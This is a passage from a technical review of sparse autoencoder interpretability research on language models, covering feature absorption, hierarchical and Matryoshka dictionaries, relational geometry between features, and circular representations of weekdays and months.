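The absorbed dictionary also complicates measuring angles. Its dog vector, (1, 1), includes the animal vector, just as a child's concept vector includes its parent's in the hierarchy paper by Park, Choe and colleagues. The faithful dictionary's dog vector, (0, 1), corresponds to the difference between child and parent. The first dog vector is at 45 degrees to the animal vector and the second is at 90 degrees, although both dictionaries describe the same hidden states. An angle between two features can therefore reflect the autoencoder's training as much as the model's geometry.

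### Absorption in real models

Chanin and colleagues tested language models on first letters because every correct answer is known. "Short" always starts with S, just as a dog is always an animal. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B identified words starting with S fairly well (F1 score 0.81) but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The word feature's vector had only a small component along the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S", but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

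Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect. The gap was therefore in the dictionary, since the model still represented and used the general concept for this word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the parent feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over. In simulations, they also found partial absorption, where the parent feature stays active but too weakly. This happened even when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

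Making the dictionary smaller causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an autoencoder with room for only one feature when the data contain a parent feature and a child feature. It learns mostly the parent mixed with some of the child, and the learned feature's cosine similarity to the child is about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. For example, an "animal" feature learned this way would include part of the "dog" feature.

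Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, studies the choice between a single parent feature and separate features for its children, which that paper also calls absorption. Suppose k children are active at once, each active feature costs λ, and leaving out one child's details causes an error of α². Separate features cost kλ, while the parent alone costs λ + kα². The parent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With two children and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. The assumption that several children are active at once fits is-a relations poorly, because a word rarely refers to an apple and a pear at the same time. With only one child active, the parent alone never gives a lower loss.

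Zhang tested the prediction on WordNet families rather than first letters. In Pythia-160M, the gap between parent and child decoder vectors followed the predicted order. For families held back from the initial analysis, the partial correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and none of 500 random regroupings of siblings produced such a strong result. This suggests that features learned without labels reflect WordNet's families, although it doesn't show that the model uses them.

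### Autoencoders built for nested concepts

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the state on its own. Bussmann and colleagues used sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the animal feature is in the smallest dictionary and the dog feature is only in a larger one. If the animal feature is inactive for a dog, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, which can outweigh the benefit of reduced activation.

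With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder of the same size. Each letter needed about one feature instead of three. However, the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. This seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to know whether a model has a general concept.

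Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder. Two of them, Park and Veitch, also worked on the theory of right angles. The design follows that theory by representing "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Each general feature has its own dictionary of 16 or 64 specific features. The autoencoder uses this dictionary only when the general feature is active, and selects at most one feature from it.

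On Gemma-2-2B, this design showed less absorption than a standard autoencoder with the same number of general features. It also reconstructed hidden states better, as expected given how much capacity the specific features add. The design used fewer separate features for the same content in different languages. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active features for each English sentence with the eight for its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 were unshared, versus 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

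The learned hierarchies are looser than WordNet's. One general feature for marriage has specific features for divorce and engagement, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Another groups Stanford under the Bay Area, which is closer to a part-of relation. The network forces every specific feature to have a parent, so such pairs are not evidence that the model itself has a hierarchy.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead change how the autoencoder chooses its features. Their method, matching pursuit, selects the feature whose vector has the largest dot product with the state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. If the state is (2, 1) and the features are (1, 0) for animal and (0, 1) for dog, the method first selects animal with strength 2. This leaves (0, 1), and it then selects dog with strength 1. After each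 step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just selected. This suits a hierarchy in which each level adds a perpendicular part.

The test of matching pursuit used artificial data with 20 concepts, 11 parents and 9 children. Standard autoencoders absorbed the parents into the children. A Matryoshka autoencoder sometimes avoided this but made siblings look less similar than they were. Matching pursuit recovered the concepts perfectly when siblings were unrelated or moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), but not when they were very similar. The comparison was uneven because the other methods were held to a target of 1.36 active features on average, while matching pursuit could keep adding features until almost none of the input was left to explain. This made absorption less likely.

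The advantage has not carried over to language models. Most of Costa and colleagues' other experiments used models of images, or of images and text. Their only pure language model had about a million parameters, and they did not measure absorption in it. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in GPT-2 small. Of the methods compared, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than a standard autoencoder on both splitting and absorption.

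Cao and colleagues also question how researchers identify parents and children among features. The usual rule is that a child should be active only when its parent is. A feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", therefore counted as a parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another feature, which had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, counted as a parent of many others. Nested activity alone therefore doesn't establish an is-a relation, just as nested word lists didn't in the tests of right angles. Cao and colleagues also require the parent's vector to point in roughly the same direction as a probe for the child concept, which excludes both examples.

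### Parallelograms and associations between features

If relations such as country to capital are constant offsets, they should appear as parallelograms among an autoencoder's features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) computed the differences between pairs of feature vectors in Gemma-2-2B and looked for clusters of similar differences, but found mostly noise.

The researchers then examined the model's hidden states for word pairs whose relations were already known. The parallelograms were poor there too, partly because of word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and in the first layer the largest differences between word pairs mainly reflected length. After the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to remove length and similar distractions, the pairs formed clear clusters by relation.

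This is only partial evidence for the offsets, because the analysis needs labels showing which pairs belong to which relation to determine what counts as a distraction. The analysis can also separate small groups of random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. A stronger test would apply the directions to relations or word pairs left out of the fitting. The unlabelled search itself does not support the idea that offsets are a general rule.

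Li and colleagues did find structure on a larger scale. Features that tended to activate in the same stretches of 256 tokens also had similar vectors, and those for code and mathematics formed a distinct group. This match between co-occurrence and vector similarity was far better than for shuffled groups or random vectors. The result fits the co-occurrence account of hierarchies, but it concerns topics, and "dog" and "leash" may belong to the same topic although neither is a kind of the other.

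Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared hidden states with human associations without using an autoencoder. For each of 32 scales, such as soft to hard, they averaged the differences between ten pairs of opposites and measured where 360 words fell along the resulting direction. In Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, these positions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

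The directions overlapped substantially. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. For 32 perpendicular directions of equal length, three dimensions would account for 9%. Moving a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings of it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions. For example, moving "piano" toward "beautiful" would also tend to make the model rate it as softer.

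These side effects are a problem for the claim that moving along a direction changes only one concept. A thing can be both beautiful and hard, so Park and colleagues would call the two concepts causally separable and require their directions to be perpendicular in suitable coordinates. Kozlowski and Boutyline used ordinary coordinates and average differences, so a better direction might have fewer side effects. But the model may also have learned the association between the concepts, as people have, and then some side effects would remain. The study doesn't include is-a relations, so it isn't evidence for or against the right angles between parents and children.

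### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) present the main counterexample to "one concept, one direction" in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped autoencoder features with similar vectors and examined the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in some of these reconstructions. No single feature represents the circle, because describing a position on it takes two numbers that vary together.

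They then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the part of the hidden state that encodes a day's or month's position on the circle, and the answers changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a plot because it shows that later layers respond to the circle as a whole.

The finding refutes the claim that every concept is a single direction, but relations between concepts can still be linear. With the seven days of the week evenly spaced on a circle, adjacent days are about 51 degrees apart, so "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees. The same matrix can perform this rotation for every day, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's arithmetic on digits.

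Child concepts can also lie on a circle and still differ from their parent in directions perpendicular to the parent's vector. Suppose the vector for "day of the week" is (3, 0, 0) and the days lie on a circle around it, with Monday at (3, 1, 0) and every other day also having a first coordinate of 3. Subtracting the parent from any day then gives a vector whose first coordinate is zero, so it is perpendicular to the parent.

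The circle conflicts with the idea that the values of a category form a simplex, since a simplex for seven days needs six dimensions and a circle needs only two. If the output vectors for the days differed only by their position on a circle, the two highest-scoring days would always be neighbours. A model could never make Monday and Thursday the two most likely days, even after "The meeting is always on a Monday or a". However, the simplex result concerns the last layer, and Engels and colleagues found the circles in earlier ones. A model could therefore use a circle to calculate with days and extra dimensions to choose between them when it predicts a word.
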